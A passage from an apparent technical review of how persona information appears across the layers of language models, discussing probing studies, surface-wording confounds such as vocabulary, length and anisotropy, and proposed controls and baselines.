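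With that many locations, some will match the surveys by luck, so he picked the best head using part of the data and scored it on the rest. He did this in two ways, which gives the ranges in the table. The four columns on the right each show the correlation averaged over all the heads in a quarter of the network, so they don't depend on picking a head. Layers are counted from 0.

| Groups defined by | Groups | Best head, held-out | Layers 0–7 | Layers 8–15 | Layers 16–23 | Layers 24–31 |
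|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 18 | 0.59–0.63 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Education and income | 33 | 0.58–0.63 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Religion and party | 30 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Race and party | 28 | 0.41–0.52 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Race and ideology | 30 | 0.30–0.41 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Race and religion | 30 | 0.21–0.32 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

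(The figure of 0.44 quoted earlier for religion and party comes from a slightly stricter way of choosing the head.)

The first quarter of the network has the lowest average in all six rows, but that average is still between about half and four fifths of the best quarter's. For education and income it reaches 0.43, which is higher than any quarter's average for the four weakest types. So the choice of attributes matters more here than depth. Similarity between the group names accounts for part of the match, especially for education and income, where the names have a natural order.

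An average over 256 heads can also hide a few good ones. The best heads for each type lie between layers 8 and 28, and the best one for race and ideology is in layer 8, just after the first quarter. The location of the best match also varies between models. In Mistral-7B, the head that works for all six types is in layer 11 of 32, about a third of the way up. When Robbani repeated the measurements on Qwen3-8B-Base and two further-trained versions of it, he found similar correlations, but the head that worked across types was in layer 33 of 36, so the location did not replicate. That head scored 0.35 to 0.58 for five types and did worst on race and religion.

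Race and religion is the least reliable type. Its best head scores 0.45 with one wording of the prompt and 0.16 with another, so a persona study that used only one wording could have reported either score.

### A map of opinion that barely affects the answers

These correlations do not use the model's answers, so they do not show that a layer predicts what the model will say. A layer could arrange the groups exactly as Pew's respondents do even if the model gave every group the same reply.

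Mistral-7B comes close to doing that. The small shift Robbani found when he replaced the whole identity in the prompt is less than 2 percent of the model's total error of about 0.37. He read the model's predicted opinions from the probabilities it gave to the answer letters. In one example, 18–29-year-olds and 50–64-year-olds differ by 11 points in the survey and by 1.7 points in the model's predictions. The shift wasn't reliably in the right direction either. In two of the three types he tested this way, a group's prediction was about as likely to be closer to another group's real answers as to its own.

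On a different set of questions, the overall effect was 3.2 percent of the error, ranging from 1.0 percent for education and income to 9.2 percent for race and ideology. The internal map for education and income is one of the best, so a better map doesn't mean a larger effect on the answers. For an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, the effect was 3.9 percent. Its predictions moved in the right direction in 64 percent of pairs, though its average error was much larger, at 0.66. These results are for probabilities over answer letters. Free text may depend on identity much more, as the contrast between worried parents and central bank governors in Qin and colleagues' study suggests.

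When Robbani used activations from the point where the model answers an opinion question, the match with the surveys fell in five of the six types, from 0.67 to 0.10 for education and income and from 0.67 to 0.39 for age and party. It rose only for race and religion, from 0.33 to 0.49. The table above therefore describes a model that has read about a person but has not yet been asked a question.

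He also trained a probe on the layer 11 head to predict each group's real answers to individual questions, and tested it on groups it had not seen. Its predictions were 21 to 31 percent closer to the survey than the model's own answers. Averaging the *other* groups' real answers to the same question worked much better, even though that average ignores which group is being asked about. For age and party, the average had an error of 0.133, compared with 0.211 for the best probe and 0.300 for the model's answers. The probes had mostly learned how people in general answer a question, so their advantage over the model's answers is little evidence of hidden knowledge about the groups.

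Ranking the groups within each question shows this more directly. Because the surveys are noisy, a perfect method would reach a correlation of about 0.81 to 0.86. A probe on all of layer 11 reached 0.02 to 0.07, and the model's own answers reached 0.06 to 0.11. Over hundreds of questions, the head's activations place Democrats of different ages near one another and far from Republicans, much as their opinions do, but the activations give almost no indication of which group agrees more on a particular question, such as one about gun laws.

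### The model's own answers as the target

In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) compared activations with the model's own behaviour, which Robbani's correlations leave out. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B about 2,000 personas, roughly 1,500 synthetic descriptions and 500 literary characters. As each persona, the models answered 48 multiple-choice questions and 102 open questions about concrete situations, such as whether to invest in a friend's startup. Disagreement on the multiple-choice questions makes up one third of the behavioural distance between two personas. The other two thirds is the difference between their open answers, measured by a separate text-embedding model.

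The activations come from 40 other questions. The researchers took the vector at the last token of each answer, subtracted the vector from a run without a persona, and averaged over the questions. They built 10,000 triplets, each with an anchor persona, one from the 5 percent that behave most like it, and one from the 20 percent that behave least like it. The score is the share of triplets in which the similar persona is also closer to the anchor in activation space. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

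| Layers | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–8 | 63.1% | 62.3% | 61.5% |
| 12–16 | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| 20–24 | 65.8% | 65.2% | 64.6% |

The middle layers score highest in all three models, but the shallow layers (4 to 8) already reach about 72 percent of the middle layers' margin over chance in each model. Xu and colleagues say that shallow layers score low because they mainly encode syntax and position. They don't test this, and it doesn't explain why these layers still score 11 to 13 points above chance.

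The choice of distance measure affects the scores about as much as the choice of layer. The scores in the table use geodesic distance, which follows the shortest path through neighbouring personas and gives more weight to unusual kinds of variation. With ordinary straight-line distance, the best middle layers of the three models score 62.1, 61.5 and 60.8 percent, slightly below layers 4 to 8 with geodesic distance. Comparing layer sweeps that use different distances could therefore lead a reader to mistake this difference for an effect of depth.

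Two things also limit what can be concluded from the shallow layers' scores. The triplets are deliberately easy, since the dissimilar persona must be at least three times as far from the anchor in behaviour as the similar one, yet the best layers still fail on nearly a third of them. More importantly, the researchers read the activations after the model has written its answer, so the vocabulary problem in Qin and colleagues' sweep also applies here. It affects both the activations and the behavioural distance, because a persona's habitual words also appear in the open answers that make up most of that distance.

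The multiple-choice questions can avoid this problem, because two personas can choose the same option whatever words they habitually use. Xu and colleagues report separate scores of 63.9 to 65.2 percent for these questions, but only at the middle layer they selected for each model. Scores on them at layers 4 to 8 would be much better evidence about whether an early signal follows behaviour.

### Naming a persona and changing a judgement

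If a probe at layer 2 can tell whether the prompt said "liberal" or "conservative", it has detected which persona the prompt named. This doesn't show whether the model treats a claim about voter fraud as true because of that persona. To do that, the model has to combine the persona with the claim and with what it has learned about such people's beliefs.

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, measured the change in judgement directly. They first trained probes, with no persona in the prompt, on 9,192 uncontroversial true and false statements and on 8,000 acceptable and unacceptable actions, such as telling a supervisor truthfully that you are sick (acceptable) or lying about it (unacceptable). They set some of this data aside for testing. They then told the model in one sentence to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and applied the same probes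 to 360 contested factual claims and 300 contested actions. They read the activations at the last token before the model's answer. For each claim, the persona gap is the probability of "true" under the persona expected to endorse it, minus the probability under the opposing persona.

In the early layers, the gaps are near zero for both truth and morality. They appear at about 40 to 50 percent of the depth in eight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and they can be very large in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes at the layers chosen for the main tests give a median probability that a contested conservative action is "acceptable" of 3 to 21 percent under the liberal persona and 67 to 97 percent under the conservative one, depending on the type of probe.

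Word associations change at a similar depth. Kozlowski and colleagues scored 9,493 common words on two axes, one from liberal to conservative and one from good to bad. At layer 24 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, the two scores are almost uncorrelated without a system prompt (0.02). Under the liberal persona, words that lean liberal also lean good (a correlation of 0.75), while under the conservative persona, words that lean conservative also lean good (0.79). In the earliest layers, the relationship is weak and similar under every prompt, and the two personas show clearly opposite associations only by about half depth.

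These associations also correlate with behaviour. The researchers pushed the activations along one axis, such as soft to hard, and measured the side effect on the model's ratings of words on another, such as good to bad. Under each persona, they compared this side effect with the angle between the two axes. Across 1,056 combinations, the difference in this angle between the liberal and conservative personas had a correlation of 0.69 with the difference in side effects. But they ran this test at three quarters of the network's depth, where the personas already differ strongly, so we can't tell from it whether differences in earlier layers affect behaviour.

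The gap may be near zero in the early layers because the persona hasn't yet affected the representation of the claim, or because there isn't yet a usable representation of truth for it to affect. The gap curves alone can't distinguish these explanations. A probe that can't tell true from false at layer 3 will give every claim a probability near 50 percent, whatever the persona, so the gap will be near zero. Showing the probe's accuracy on ordinary statements next to the gap at every layer would help to decide between them. On either explanation, the persona's name could be readable at layer 2, so this result doesn't contradict the early signals in other studies.

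The study also has only two personas, which is enough to show that a judgement changes, but not to show whether a layer arranges many personas correctly. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, the linear truth probe unexpectedly rated conservative claims as more likely to be true under the liberal persona. The other significant shifts went in the expected direction.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested 15 historical personas with beliefs now known to be false, such as Darwin's belief in the luminiferous aether, the medium once thought to carry light. With a detailed system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B answered questions about its identity in character every time, but the truth probes suggested little change in what it represented as true. Similarly, Kozlowski and colleagues' probes kept most of their accuracy on uncontroversial statements under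 both political personas. A prompted persona may therefore shift a model's judgements on contested questions but barely change those on settled facts.

That interpretation is tentative, though, because the two studies used different tokens. Sturgeon and colleagues read the last token of the statement, whereas the political probes read the last token before the answer, where the model may be preparing what its character will say. The historical personas also had some effect on the probes. For all 15 personas, prompting lowered the truth scores of falsehoods, but it lowered them less for falsehoods the character would have believed than for similar ones the character would have rejected.

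### When a user's history spoils an answer

Information about the user, rather than the model's character, can also change an answer. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, studied cases where a model given a user's past chats gets a factual question wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly. They built a benchmark from the chat histories of 500 users, with one factual and one personal question for each. They trained a linear probe on the final token at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B to separate cases where the history had made a factual answer wrong from cases where the model needed the history to answer correctly.

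The probe is close to chance in the early layers, improves quickly in the middle ones and stays accurate in the late ones. Sun and colleagues also calculated how much probability each layer gives to the correct answer, with and without the history. The two curves differ most in the upper layers, so they chose layer 25 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B for their correction method. This second measurement is biased towards late layers because it turns a layer's activations into word probabilities, and early activations are not yet in a form that predicts the next word well. It could easily miss an early effect of the history.

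The probe has a different problem, because its two kinds of case also differ in the type of question asked. The spoiled answers come from questions about public facts, often ones that require combining several facts, while the helpful histories go with questions about the user's own past conversations. A probe could score well in the late layers by recognizing the type of question, without detecting any damage to the model's factual judgement.

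If so, its failure in the early layers is puzzling, because the type of question should be fairly obvious from the words. Harada and Hamada's probes could identify the trait in a short statement from the final token about a fifth of the way up the layers. The prompts with chat histories are far longer, so it may take more layers for the relevant information to reach the final token. A cleaner comparison would use only factual questions asked with a history, and train the probe to separate those the model gets wrong because of the history from those it still gets right.

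## Surface explanations of an early-layer signal

A probe can sort prompts by type of question instead of by the property it was meant to detect, and layer sweeps for personas run the same risk. Besides meaning, personas differ in their names, the length and tone of their descriptions, and the vocabulary of their answers, all of which can affect the first few layers. An early layer can therefore track behaviour without representing anything about what governors or parents are like. At least five mechanisms can produce this result, and they lead to different curves across depth. The most informative point is often the first, the token embeddings before any layer has run.

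### Role words and copies of them

Role names differ, so a read-out at the role words can distinguish personas using the embeddings alone, as a lookup table could. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) shows how little such accuracy can mean. It probed language models for the dictionary form of a word, which is the same for "governor" and "governors", and accuracy was high in the early layers. But selectivity, the margin over the probe's score on control labels, was close to zero at every depth, which the paper attributes to surface correlations. Probes for grammatical inflection had a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6.

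Ordering roles takes more information than telling them apart, but embeddings can often do both, because training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. A role with "neighbourhood" in its name will usually belong lower on the Granularity scale than one with "national", so a direction that separates local words from national ones will put many roles in order. Roles with similar names also tend to produce similar answers, so distances between name embeddings can correlate with distances in behaviour before the model has computed anything about the roles. If this is the whole explanation, the signal should be at full strength in the embeddings and stay level or fade in later layers.

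Where every prompt ends in the same token, as in Harada and Hamada's study, persona information can reach that token only through attention. In the first layer, attention has only embeddings to work with. Leaving aside the rescaling that models apply first, each attention head adds

$$a_T = \sum_{j \le T} w_{Tj}\, V e_j$$

to the vector at the last position $T$. Here $e_j$ is the embedding of token $j$, $V$ is a matrix that stays fixed after training, and $w_{Tj}$ is the share of attention that position $T$ gives to token $j$. "Central", "bank" and "governor" contribute separately, and "governor" contributes in the same direction for a bank as for a prison. After this step, two personas differ only as two weighted lists of words. The MLP in the same layer can start to combine them, and from the second layer onwards attention can fetch vectors that already combine several words.

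If attention is copying single words, probe accuracy should therefore be exactly at chance in the embeddings and jump at the first layer. A later rise is harder to interpret, since by then attention may be copying a processed phrase instead. Harada and Hamada's probes reach high accuracy by about layer 6 or 7 of 32, which is consistent with copying either words or phrases. Qin and colleagues could order their 75 roles at layer 18 from tokens that were the same for every role, so attention must have carried the role information to those tokens. A result from one layer doesn't show how early the information arrived.

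### The vocabulary of the answers

Averaging over generated answers brings words in more directly. At the embedding stage, the average for role $r$ is

$$\bar{e}_r = \sum_w p_r(w)\, e_w$$

where $p_r(w)$ is the share of the answer's tokens that are the word $w$. The difference between two roles is then $\sum_w \left(p_r(w) - p_s(w)\right) e_w$, which is a comparison of word counts and nothing else. If the governor's answers contain more of "inflation" and the parent's more of "kids", the vector points from one set of words towards the other. With 1,200 answers per role, as in Qin and colleagues' study, even answers of 200 tokens would give 240,000 tokens per role, so small differences in habit would show up reliably. The early layers add to this average without erasing it.

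Such a vector correlates with behaviour because it contains the behaviour, so the correlation should be present from the embeddings onwards and need not rise. In the Granularity result, the five levels first came out in the right order at layer 3. Word counts should have ordered them in the layers below as well, but institutions and nations are so close together that a swap between those two could have spoiled the order there. The rank correlation over all 75 roles is more informative. Qin and colleagues report that it stays between about 0.93 and 0.96 across the layers of Qwen3-8B. If this range includes the lowest layers, the curve is as flat as word counts would predict. Their check with identical answer text shows that differences in vocabulary aren't needed for the order at layer 18, but it doesn't settle whether they are needed at layer 3.

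Measures of behaviour that rely on text embeddings of the answers, like Xu and colleagues' distance, can have the same weakness. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) shows how much shared wording can raise scores on a measure of this general type. For each document in a summarization benchmark, the researchers had a language model write a text that overlapped heavily in wording but was not a summary. BERTScore, which compares texts through a model's internal vectors, rated this text at least as high as the real summary in 64 percent of cases. BARTScore, which relies on the probabilities a model gives to the text, did so in 20 percent. Xu and colleagues used a different measure, so the 64 percent doesn't carry over to their study.

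### Template, length and tone

A persona prompt can range from a single sentence to a biography of 2,000 tokens. Information about length can reach the last token in the first layer, because attention weights add up to 1 and a longer prompt tends to spread them more thinly. If the long descriptions mostly belong to one type of persona, a probe can score well by detecting length. It can also use differences in template or tone, for instance if a researcher describes officials in formal language and parents in casual language. If these differences explain the signal, it should appear as soon as attention has run, or even in the embeddings if the read-out includes the differing words, and it should disappear once the prompts match in length, template and tone.

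Qin and colleagues used the same five templates for every role, so the templates cannot explain the order of the roles, and their controls for emotion and formality make tone alone an unlikely explanation at layer 18. They acknowledge that scale remains correlated with authority, institutional vocabulary, abstraction and time horizon. These are harder to classify, because institutional vocabulary is a matter of wording, while a long time horizon is arguably part of what it means to be a central bank governor.

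An intervention that changes a model's persona can also change the length of its answers. When Qin and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards the individual end on general policy prompts, its answers grew from 589 to 865 tokens on average, and many became repetitive. An average over those answers would reflect the repetition as well as the change of perspective.

### Activations that share a direction

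The choice of distance measure can also create or hide a pattern. A model's activations often share a large component, so they all point in nearly the same direction, a property known as anisotropy. Suppose the activations are (100, 1, 0) for a parent persona, (100, 3, 0) for a shopkeeper and (100, 0, 1) for a governor. If the shared first number is removed, the parent and the shopkeeper point the same way, with a cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) of 0, and the governor is perpendicular to both, with a distance of 1. If it is kept, the parent appears closer to the governor, at a distance of about 0.0001, than to the shopkeeper, at about 0.0002.

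The reversal happens because, for small deviations $a$ and $b$ at right angles to a large common vector $\mu$,

$$1 - \cos(\mu + a,\, \mu + b) \approx \frac{\lVert a - b \rVert^2}{2 \lVert \mu \rVert^2}$$

The distance now depends on the size of the deviations as well as their direction. Stating the same persona more emphatically in the prompt can therefore make it look like a very different persona.

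RSA uses only ranks, so it doesn't show when differences are tiny. At a final token that all prompts share, the first few layers may have added very little that differs between personas, so a high rank correlation there could rest on differences of a thousandth of the vector's length. Tikhomirova and Wulff cite earlier reports of anisotropy in final layers, so cosine distance could distort a depth profile at both ends. If it does, subtracting the average activation at each layer would change the curve's shape. Persona vectors are less affected, because subtracting one average from another removes what the two share.

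### Wording at different depths

These concerns would matter less for later layers if models replaced wording with meaning as they went along. Rizwan and colleagues tested this with sets of three sentences. One set has "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building", the paraphrase "The building contains the parked motorcycle", and a distractor that changes only "inside" to "outside" in the first sentence. A layer succeeds if the two sentences with the same meaning are closer to each other than either is to the distractor, which would happen one time in three if the distances were in random order. The researchers ran 4,752 such sets of image captions and 125,000 comparisons of factual prompts through versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, including a 3-billion-parameter Llama, and through two models trained to produce text embeddings.

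Errors due to shared words occurred throughout the models' layers, though they were less common in the later ones. Even the embedding models, which were almost perfect on the factual prompts, had trouble with captions in which only an attribute or a relation had changed.

A second experiment used linear probes to recover each token's identity from its own activation. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, as the explanation from role words requires. It fell to its lowest around the middle, partly recovered and then dropped again near the output. However, shared words distorted the distances between sentences most in the middle layers, at roughly 40 to 60 percent of depth. Both results can hold only if wording can still affect these distances after the exact words have become hard to recover. Therefore, neither a failed word probe at layer 16 nor the late appearance of a persona signal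 proves that the signal is about meaning.

Averaging over all tokens usually separated meaning from wording better than reading out the last token did, most clearly for the factual prompts. The averages were also less sensitive to the instruction in front of the sentence. When Rizwan and colleagues varied that instruction for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, the layer curves had a distance correlation (a measure of dependence with a maximum of 1) of 0.993 for averages and 0.78 for the last token. Most of the variation in the last-token curves came in the second half of the network.

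Tikhomirova and Wulff looked for an order in which properties of single words appear across layers. They trained probes on random samples of 4,000 words and calculated a centre of mass for each property, which is the average layer position weighted by how far each layer's selectivity exceeds that of the worst layer. The centre was earlier for usage properties such as frequency and later for concreteness and emotional tone. This order was broadly similar across models. For words averaged over natural sentences, every pair of models had a rank correlation above 0.30, and some pairs with the same architecture exceeded 0.70. Adding context also raised selectivity for all 58 properties, by a median of 0.112, so part of what the probes detect as word meaning depends on the surrounding text.

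This order partly supports the older expectation that wording comes before meaning, but the profiles were so flat that a property with a later centre doesn't necessarily first appear in late layers. If emotional tone is already fairly readable in the lower layers, a persona that differs from others in emotional tone should be readable there too, though this extrapolates from single words in larger models to personas in small ones. More directly, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found in *Who's asking?* that vectors for user personas in a 13-billion-parameter model follow the form of the text in early layers and its meaning from the middle layers onwards.

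### Paraphrase and length

If an early signal depends on particular words, rewriting the text should weaken it. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has 32 layers. They used a language model to write 500 pairs of short texts for each of the Big Five traits. Both texts in a pair describe the same situation, but one shows a reaction typical of people high in the trait and the other a reaction typical of people low in it. They then looked for sparse autoencoder features that were active in many more texts of one kind than the other. From these, they picked one feature per trait that also changed the model's writing in the expected direction when they added or subtracted it. Finally, they rewrote all the pairs with substantially different vocabulary and sentence structure.

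| Trait | Layer | Original texts: active in high / low | Gap | Rewritten texts: active in high / low | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 6 | 234 / 102 | 132 | 208 / 113 | 95 |
| Conscientiousness | 7 | 347 / 31 | 316 | 349 / 20 | 329 |
| Agreeableness | 9 | 202 / 45 | 157 | 224 / 64 | 160 |
| Neuroticism | 12 | 322 / 48 | 274 | 252 / 101 | 151 |
| Extraversion | 13 | 429 / 110 | 319 | 446 / 148 | 298 |

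Two of the features are in the first quarter of the network. The conscientiousness feature distinguishes the rewritten texts slightly better than the originals, even though Zhang and colleagues chose it for its performance on the originals, and a feature chosen that way would normally do somewhat worse on new text. The openness feature loses more than a quarter of its gap and is barely above the study's threshold of 80. The largest loss is at layer 12, so the early features in this small set are not especially fragile.

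Rewriting a text changes its words but keeps them in the same area of meaning. A feature that responds to "tidy", "organized" and "methodical" alike would still respond after rewriting, and a difference in average embeddings would also remain, because synonyms have similar vectors. The agreeableness feature tends to be active on words for empathy and compassion. The conscientiousness feature often peaks at the boundaries of a text, where the token itself has little to do with the trait, so attention must have gathered the information from earlier words by layer 7. This makes a simple word detector unlikely, but attention could still be copying information from a weighted list of related words. The texts also describe how people react and don't assign the model a role.

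Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, varied the persona descriptions themselves. They took final-layer activations, averaged them over the model's answers, and measured the mean distance between personas. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, three paraphrases of the same personas gave 8.50, 8.30 and 8.50. Descriptions of different lengths, with the same underlying attributes, gave these results:

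| Tokens in the description | 12 (table format) | 15 | 150 | 1,080 | 1,570 | 2,050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance between personas | 5.87 | 7.09 | 7.85 | 5.63 | 8.92 | 8.24 |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe the representations as relatively stable under both paraphrasing and changes in length. That fits the results for paraphrasing but overstates the stability under changes in length, where the lowest value is 37 percent below the highest. In another experiment with the same model, adding education to personas defined by age and gender reduced the mean distance by 44 percent, which they interpret as a collapse of differences between personas. Changing the length alone can therefore have an effect nearly as large as their main effect, although the values don't rise or fall steadily with length.

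The paraphrase result is also weaker than it looks, because a mean distance can stay constant even when rewording changes the representations of individual personas. For example, the mean would not change if rewording swapped the positions of the young woman and the old man. A study would have to compare each persona with its own paraphrases to show that the persona keeps its representation. The vectors are also from the final layer and averaged over answers, so the stability could come from similar answers and can't establish anything about the early layers.

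### Why a lexical signal can still matter

An early signal in a sweep may still be relevant to behaviour even if it comes entirely from role words.

"Lexical" can refer to a word's identity or to what a model has learned about the word. A token ID contains only the identity, but an embedding contains both. Qin and colleagues point to two earlier papers that extracted directions with social or semantic meaning from word embeddings, *The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2019) and *SemAxis* (An, Kwak and Ahn, 2018). *The Geometry of Culture* used these directions to study the meanings of social class. If word vectors contain information about class, the vector for "governor" can contain information about institutions before the first layer runs. An early signal explained by embeddings may therefore be social knowledge that the model learned in training and retrieves by looking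 up a word.

If two runs use the same question and template, with random sampling switched off, any difference in the answers must come from the role words and pass through the early layers. Some lexical information in those layers is therefore bound to matter, but the direction a researcher has measured may not be part of it. A probe could separate "physician" from "doctor" perfectly at layer 1 even if the model gives the same advice under both names.

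There is some evidence that surface form affects outputs even when the meaning stays the same. Rizwan and colleagues used a method called AlphaEdit to change single facts in a model's weights, then tested prompts about other facts, whose answers should not have changed. The model's most likely next token changed for 56.6 percent of the prompts that shared wording with the edited one, and for 49.3 percent of prompts that asked for the same unrelated facts in different words. Shared wording accounts for only about seven points of the damage, but this is a difference in the model's output, which distances between activations cannot establish.

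Persona descriptions provide a second example. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had persona-prompted models predict whether brands' social media posts would get high or low engagement. With the same attributes written at different lengths, accuracy ranged from 53.8 to 63.7 percent, again without a steady trend, though some of this variation may be noise. In a separate test of moral judgements, adding 1,200 to 1,500 tokens of detail to a persona changed its agreement with human answers only slightly, from 0.82 to 0.78 for the best persona and from 0.46 to 0.50 for one of the worst. So the form of a description may affect some tasks much more than others. Patching gender-associated wording is a more direct way to test whether a model uses that wording.

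The same role word could control one part of an answer but not another. "Governor" may be enough to make the model write formally, so that a bank governor and a prison governor both sound official. An early layer containing little more than that word would then correctly predict their tone, but not which of them would bring up interest rates. The model has to combine "governor" with "bank" or "prison" to determine that. A behavioural distance that mixes tone with content would make the early layer appear to predict both.

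## Controls that separate wording from meaning

Prompts about a bank governor and a prison governor use the same title for different jobs, so comparing them can show whether a layer responds to the title or the job. Researchers can also measure how well the words predict behaviour without the model's deeper layers, which doesn't require changing the prompts. Each control holds only some things fixed, so no single control rules out every surface explanation of an early signal.

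### Changing the prompt

| Change | Example | Holds fixed | Rules out | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "You are a central bank governor" becomes "Answer as the governor of a central bank" | The role | A response to one exact wording | Shared title words and synonyms |
| Held-out role words | Fit a probe on parents and governors, test it on shopkeepers and ministers | The template and the label | Memorized names | Words that both sets of roles share |
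| Description without the title | "You set interest rates for the whole country" | The role | A response to the title alone | The description's own vocabulary and length |
| Negation | "You are not a central bank governor" | Every word except "not" | A simple detector for role words | Whether the model takes on the negated role anyway |
| Reassignment | "You are a worried parent. Your neighbour is a central bank governor", and the reverse | Every word | Any explanation based on word counts | The order of the words |

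Reassignment is the strictest of these changes. Both prompts contain the same words equally often, so their average embeddings are identical. A layer can tell them apart by combining "you" with the right role, but also by favouring whichever role comes first. Swapping the two sentences in each prompt controls for order and gives four prompts, with each role assigned to the model once in the first sentence and once in the second. If a layer represents the model's own role, its score should match the role after "You are" in all four.

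The researcher also has to check the model's answers, because a model told that it is not a governor may still talk about inflation. A signal that follows the word "governor" would then predict its behaviour correctly. The position of the negation matters too. In "A central bank governor is what you are not", the vector at "governor" can't reflect the negation at any layer, because "not" comes later.

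The sentence test that Rizwan and colleagues used on image captions would adapt well to personas. The first sentence could be "You are a nurse and your sister is a judge", the paraphrase "You care for patients on a hospital ward, and your sister presides over a court", and the distractor "You are a judge and your sister is a nurse". To pass, a layer would have to place the first two closer to each other than either is to the distractor. This kind of change is hard even for embedding models, so an early layer that fails on personas should also be tested on ordinary sentences, to see whether the failure is related to roles.

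Neither Qin and colleagues nor Robbani reassigned or negated roles. Qin and colleagues did hold out roles when building the Granularity Axis. The rank correlation with level was still 0.934 in both models, although the five levels were no longer in perfect order in Qwen3-8B. So the axis doesn't depend on memorized names, but it could easily depend on shared words. Three of the five prompt wordings name the role's level, and all five include a description of the role. The word "nation" or "national" appears in the name or description of ten of the fifteen institutions and in none of the thirty individuals and groups. A held-out education minister therefore has a word in common with the central bank governor, a role used to define the axis, and that word hints at the level of both. A stricter split would hold out words as well as roles.

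Qin and colleagues also looked at titles by dividing the roles into generic ones (such as a worried parent) and ones with more specific titles. The levels stayed in order within both groups, with rank correlations of about 0.86 for the generic roles and 0.81 for the specific ones. But generic roles are mostly at the lower levels and specific ones at the higher levels, so they treat this as supporting evidence only. Every prompt contains both the title and the description, and testing each one alone would show how much it contributes.

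### Random labels and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced selectivity, the difference between a probe's score on the real task and its score on a control task with meaningless labels. The control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorizing which word has which one. Rizwan and colleagues credit the paper with strengthening layer-wise probing.

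For personas, a researcher could randomly assign each of 75 roles to group A or B, fit a probe for these groups on four prompt templates and test it on a fifth. Suppose a probe trained the same way separates high-level from low-level roles with 97 percent accuracy, but the random-group probe reaches 94 percent. The selectivity is then 3 points, and the 97 percent is hardly evidence of anything beyond the ability to recognize 75 names. If accuracy on the random groups were only 60 percent, the role-level probe would have to be using something that roles at the same level have in common.

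A probe that scores higher on real role categories than on randomly grouped roles could still be relying on vocabulary that roles in the same category share and randomly grouped roles lack. The control task is also useless when the test roles are new to the probe. Nothing in the training data predicts a new role's random label, so the control score is at chance and selectivity is just the probe's margin over chance on the real task.

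### Baselines without the studied layers

| Baseline | What it uses | What a layer shows by beating it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | Word counts in the prompt | Counting the words is not enough | Word order, and similarity between different words |
| Embedding layer | The model's vectors for single words | Later processing adds something | Whether it adds a role or only a phrase |
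| Separate sentence encoder | Another model's vector for the whole prompt | The layer holds something the encoder misses | Wording that the encoder represents badly |
| Untrained copy | The same architecture with random weights | Training matters | Whether the model learned roles or only which words are similar |
| Another trained model | The same prompt, read by a different model | The information is not obvious to any language model | Whether the studied model is simply a better reader |

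To be fair, a baseline must go through the same steps as the layer, with the same personas, data split and distance measure. If the layer's activations are averaged over an answer, the baseline should average the embeddings of the answer's tokens. If the activations come from a final token shared by all prompts, that token's embedding is the same for every persona, so it can't separate them. Robbani could not compare layer 1 with the embeddings for this reason. (Layers 1 and 2 arrange his groups in nearly the same way, with a correlation of 0.90, and both correlate at 0.78 with layer 11.) Averaging the embeddings of the identity words would have given him a usable baseline.

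An untrained copy of the model only partly controls for wording. A probe may well identify roles in it, because random embeddings still differ from word to word and random attention still mixes them. But "doctor" and "physician" are no more alike in such a copy than "doctor" and "banana". A probe could therefore do better on the trained model just because training has given similar words similar vectors. A researcher can control for this by keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing only the layers above them.

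The best example of using another model as a baseline comes from outside persona research. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) studied how Llama-3.3-70B, which is far larger than the small models covered here, responded to 100 mildly awkward requests, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. The model answered 42 of them with a clarifying question instead of doing the task. The study used a linear probe at every fourth layer to predict, from the last token before the answer, whether the model would ask a question. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of response, so guessing gives 0.50.

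The probe scored 0.63 at layer 0, 0.74 at layer 20, and 0.83 to 0.87 from layer 36 onwards. But the requests that drew a question were also more ambiguous, which any model might detect. Jalal-Kamali therefore fitted the same kind of probe to Llama-3.2-1B, which had produced none of the answers. That probe reached 0.72 at the deepest layer tested. Probes on the large model's late layers scored about 14 points higher, so the ambiguity of the prompt doesn't fully explain their scores. However, Jalal-Kamali notes that a larger model may also extract more detail from the same prompt.

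Every tested layer from layer 4 upwards scored better than probes fitted to shuffled labels, so by that standard the signal begins very early. But layer 20, a quarter of the way up the 80 layers, scored 0.74, only two points above the 1B model, and the standard error of such a score with 100 requests is four or five points. So there is little sign that the first quarter of the network contained anything about the coming answer that a much smaller model couldn't get from the prompt. An early layer could still represent some meaning without beating the 1B model, because the deepest layer of that model represents far more than word counts.

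The equivalent for small persona models would be to use a 1B model's activations to predict how an 8B model's personas behave on the same prompts.

### Taking wording out of a correlation

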